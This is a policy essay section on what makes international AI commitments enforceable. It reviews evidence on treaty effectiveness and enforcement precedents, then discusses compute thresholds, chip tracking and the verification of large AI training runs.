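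The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime had more success with latecomers. About 80 states have joined, including Brazil and Nigeria, which did not help negotiate it. But India has stayed out, partly because it had no role in drafting the text, and Russia campaigned for the rival UN convention. Starting small did not stop the convention from growing, but it gave opponents another reason not to join. For an AI agreement that starts small, the most important question is whether China or the United States would be among the states that refuse.

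## What makes an international AI commitment enforceable

States that join an AI agreement, even a ratified treaty, can ignore it if the other members would not notice or would do nothing. Research on older treaties gives some idea of how often treaties change what states do, and which provisions help.

### What studies of treaties have found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a Canadian professor of global health law, and his colleagues published a review of research on treaties' effects in the journal *PNAS*. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured those effects, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. When they combined the results of the 82 better studies, they found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments had intended. Treaties on the environment,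 human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

The researchers also compared provisions for enforcement, complaints, oversight and transparency in the treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects, which fits the trade-off between breadth and depth, though the authors call this pattern only suggestive.

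The evidence for enforcement is weaker than it sounds. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that the analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. States may also agree to penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful estimated effects, but every UN member except the United States has ratified it, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with the members.

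The timing of treaties' effects matters to anyone who hopes that AI declarations will become treaties. Studies found the largest effects at signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none at entry into force. Hoffman infers that treaties work mainly by changing what governments expect of one another. But governments may also change their laws before they ratify, leaving little to change later. For instance, states were already applying the Rotterdam Convention's rules on hazardous chemicals when it took legal effect.

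Many treaties contain little that could enforce them. Koremenos examined a random sample from the UN's treaty collection in *The Continent of International Law*. About half the agreements provide for settling disputes and just over half provide for monitoring, though monitoring may only mean that states report on themselves. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements have formal punishment provisions, but far fewer environmental and security agreements do. Among disarmament agreements, 63% give an international organisation a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

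Koremenos thinks states mostly leave out provisions they do not need. Once countries have agreed on a technical standard, none of them gains by departing from it, so they have no use for penalties. By this reasoning, a limit on AI training would need penalties, but a shared system for classifying AI incidents would not.

### States that join and states that do not

Estimates of what treaties achieve are unreliable partly because states choose whether to join. Suppose five countries that already require safety tests for AI models sign a treaty requiring them, while five countries without such a rule stay out. A year later, every member requires tests and no outsider does, but the treaty has changed nothing. The opposite bias can arise when governments with bad records join to improve their image, since members may then look worse than outsiders even though the treaty has helped.

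Political scientists have argued over a case of the first kind, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted the rule generally kept to it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, questioned whether the commitment caused this, since the governments that signed may have been those already likely to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments likely to comply and hold them to their promise. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method.

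Some studies found more human rights abuses in states that had joined human rights treaties. The Monkey Cage's *Do human rights treaties work* (2013) reports that Yonatan Lupu attributes this to which states join. To compare similar states, he estimated governments' preferences with a method other researchers use on votes in Congress. Murdie's *Human Rights Treaties are Like Virginity Pledges, Part Deux* reports that Lupu found the UN convention on discrimination against women improved women's political, economic and social rights.

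In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argues that human rights treaties can work even when foreign governments do not enforce them, because ratification gives citizens a promise to cite in court and in protests. She expects the largest effects in countries whose political system is changing, since people in stable democracies already have most of the rights and people in stable autocracies have little chance of winning them. Her statistics link ratification to better practices on average, and she also traces campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel. Hoffman's average could miss effects that occur in only some countries.

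Simmons later tested whether people care about treaties. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012) reports that she asked people whether governments should follow rules against psychologically abusing detainees, even at a cost to intelligence work. When respondents were told that the country had ratified the Convention Against Torture, the share answering yes rose from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. The respondents were students, academics and people at international relations conferences, who probably take treaties more seriously than most voters.

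Simmons expects the largest effects in countries unlike the United States and China. American campaigners could still use an AI treaty to press for the federal safety rules they want but do not yet have. Chinese campaigners would have far less opportunity to do so.

### Five ways to enforce a commitment

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members and later to stop exporting to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, so a country that exported refrigerators could lose customers by staying out. Countries have phased out 98% of the substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. The trade rules were only part of the reason, since companies had also developed substitutes and richer members paid for poorer ones to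 switch.

The protocol also required members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided such a ban was not feasible. A ban on goods made using AI from uncertified countries would face the same difficulty.

Inspectors can miss a breach, or find one and be unable to end it. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it. The inspectors missed much of Iraq's weapons programme because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Later, in 1992, their samples showed that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council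 in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, relies on peer review with financial consequences. Its assessors check whether a country has the necessary laws and whether they work. In June 2018 the task force put Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Pakistan tightened its laws, completed 34 agreed actions and came off the list in October 2022. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, though some listed countries may have been losing investors anyway.

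Civil aviation has a similar system, which Trager and colleagues use as a model for their plan to certify countries' supervision of AI. A UN agency audits each country's safety regulator and publishes the results. The American regulator can then ban the airlines of a country that falls short, so a government with a lax regulator puts its airlines' business at risk.

Two parties can also enforce an agreement by reciprocity. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each make 18 inspections a year. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States withheld data in return. It could do this without anyone's permission, but doing so did not persuade Russia to resume participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

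States can enforce an agreement through retaliation only if they have something worth withholding. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade agreements, in which states exchange concessions they can suspend, with human rights treaties, which involve no comparable exchange. AI commitments could be of either type. The United States could stop sharing test results if China stopped, and the same threat could help protect their planned incident channel. But if one government let a company release an untested model, the other would only add to the danger by doing the same.

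Domestic courts can enforce a promise when other states have no reason to. In 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled against government limits on a drug that helps stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. *The WHO Tobacco Convention*, a commentary on health treaties, describes the ruling as enforcing both the constitution and international law, although it rested mainly on the constitution. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied more directly on a treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. An AI treaty could have similar effects in the Netherlands, but is unlikely to in a country whose courts do not rule against the government on important matters.

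### A promise to report large training runs

No group of states that includes the United States and China has agreed to report every large training run before it starts, but two detailed proposals include comparable duties. Trager and colleagues suggest that each country license data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips and the development of models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ computing operations.

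The other proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is severe, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

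**What must be defined.** The threshold determines how small a site the parties must be able to find. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training if the developer gets half of its 16-bit capacity. At that rate, runs would take roughly this long:

| H100 chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
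| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 3 weeks |

The institute's draft would allow at most sixteen chips outside monitored sites. Newer chips are faster, so the same run needs fewer of them.

The parties also have to decide what counts as one training run. A developer could stay below the threshold by splitting training into three stages, or by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Counting all the operations that contributed to the final model would prevent this but would require records of the earlier work.

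The reporting promise needs an explicit rule on military projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that other countries have exemptions like the EU AI Act's for defence and national security, and often regulate those fields through unpublished rules. If the promise had the same exemption, a government could keep a project off the list by moving it to the defence ministry.

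Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development for other countries to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could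 finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days.

Energy use and company records can help inspectors identify large training runs once they know where a site is. These runs draw high, steady power, and cloud companies already record customers' chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and planning, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Software can use such records to tell training from other work when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested this method against customers who disguise their training as other work.

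Companies could report on their compliance to their governments, and governments to one another, but other parties would have good reason to doubt the reports. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) notes that experts routinely challenge the reliability of countries' assessments of their own readiness for health emergencies. Trager's plan has an international organisation check each national regulator. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council and also let each gather its own intelligence.

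Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into checking declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. They describe six largely independent methods:

- security features built into chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power and similar signals;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
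- national intelligence.

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical methods will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

Sensors would have to be accurate enough to detect small undeclared runs. For example, at the rate assumed above, a data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. An undeclared run of 10²⁴ operations would use 8% of that, so inspectors could miss it if they could estimate the total only to within 10%.

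Researchers have begun to work on these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers the connection between a data centre and the outside world, but not how to find undeclared sites. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. Inspectors would need methods that work across thousands of chips whose owner may be trying to mislead the inspectors. Physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

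Under Trager's plan, a country that breached the rules would face trade restrictions, which every other country might have to impose to keep its own certificate. Governments would then punish violators by default, without having to find the political will to do so. But if a country with a very large market left, others might follow and the system could fall apart.

The institute's draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions, and would let countries disrupt a project if those failed. Disruption would be far out of proportion to a late report, so a reporting agreement would need milder steps, perhaps a deadline for correcting the record, then an inspection, then a halt to chip deliveries. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as governments do with nuclear inspections. Otherwise a state could avoid any penalty by refusing inspections.

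### Secrecy, smaller models and efficiency

Companies and governments fear that inspectors would steal their models. The fear has some basis, since states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Trager and colleagues, who note this precedent, propose reducing the risk by leaving company inspections to national regulators, but a rival government may not trust those regulators.

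Baker and colleagues describe a technical alternative in which inspectors could have part of a training run repeated on a small, sealed computer cluster that both governments had examined. The inspectors could check whether the result matched the developer's declaration without seeing the model. This approach is good in principle, but someone still has to build the clusters and show that neither government can tamper with them.

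Another objection is that small models can be dangerous too. As the threshold falls, inspectors have to look for smaller buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other controls do. They reply that tracking and monitoring would still work for chips already in the system. If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. This is a strong argument for starting early, but it does not cover consumer hardware or models that people have already downloaded.

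Efficiency gains gradually weaken any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. By then, a training run of 10²² operations, which their draft would exempt from monitoring, could match one of 10²⁴ from when the agreement began. A single discovery can also speed up this decline. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, accounts for about two years' worth of progress.

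Trager and colleagues would adjust the threshold over time, which works only while inspectors can find the smaller sites it would cover. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, and think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Watching those people would be intrusive, and it would become less effective as AI systems did more of the research. A reporting promise can be useful without such drastic measures, because even if its threshold lasted only a few years, governments would know more about the largest projects during that time.

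### Conditions for an enforceable AI commitment

1. **The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a breach.** New START set numbers for warheads and inspections, which made it hard to dispute what each side owed.
2. **Someone other than the member checks, including at undeclared sites.** Iraq hid much of its weapons programme from inspectors who looked mainly where it told them to.
3. **A breach has a cost that the violator cares about.** Pakistan changed its laws to get off a financial list, whereas the response to North Korea did not stop it from building a bomb. Hoffman's review also favours penalties over transparency alone, although it covers few treaties.
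4. **Membership is worth more than staying out.** The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions on outsiders with money for poorer members.
5. **People inside the country can demand compliance.** Simmons's research and the Dutch climate case support this for countries with independent courts. Elsewhere, other states would have to supply the pressure.
6. **The parties can update the rule quickly.** If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that takes four years to amend could be about 80 times too high by the time it changes.
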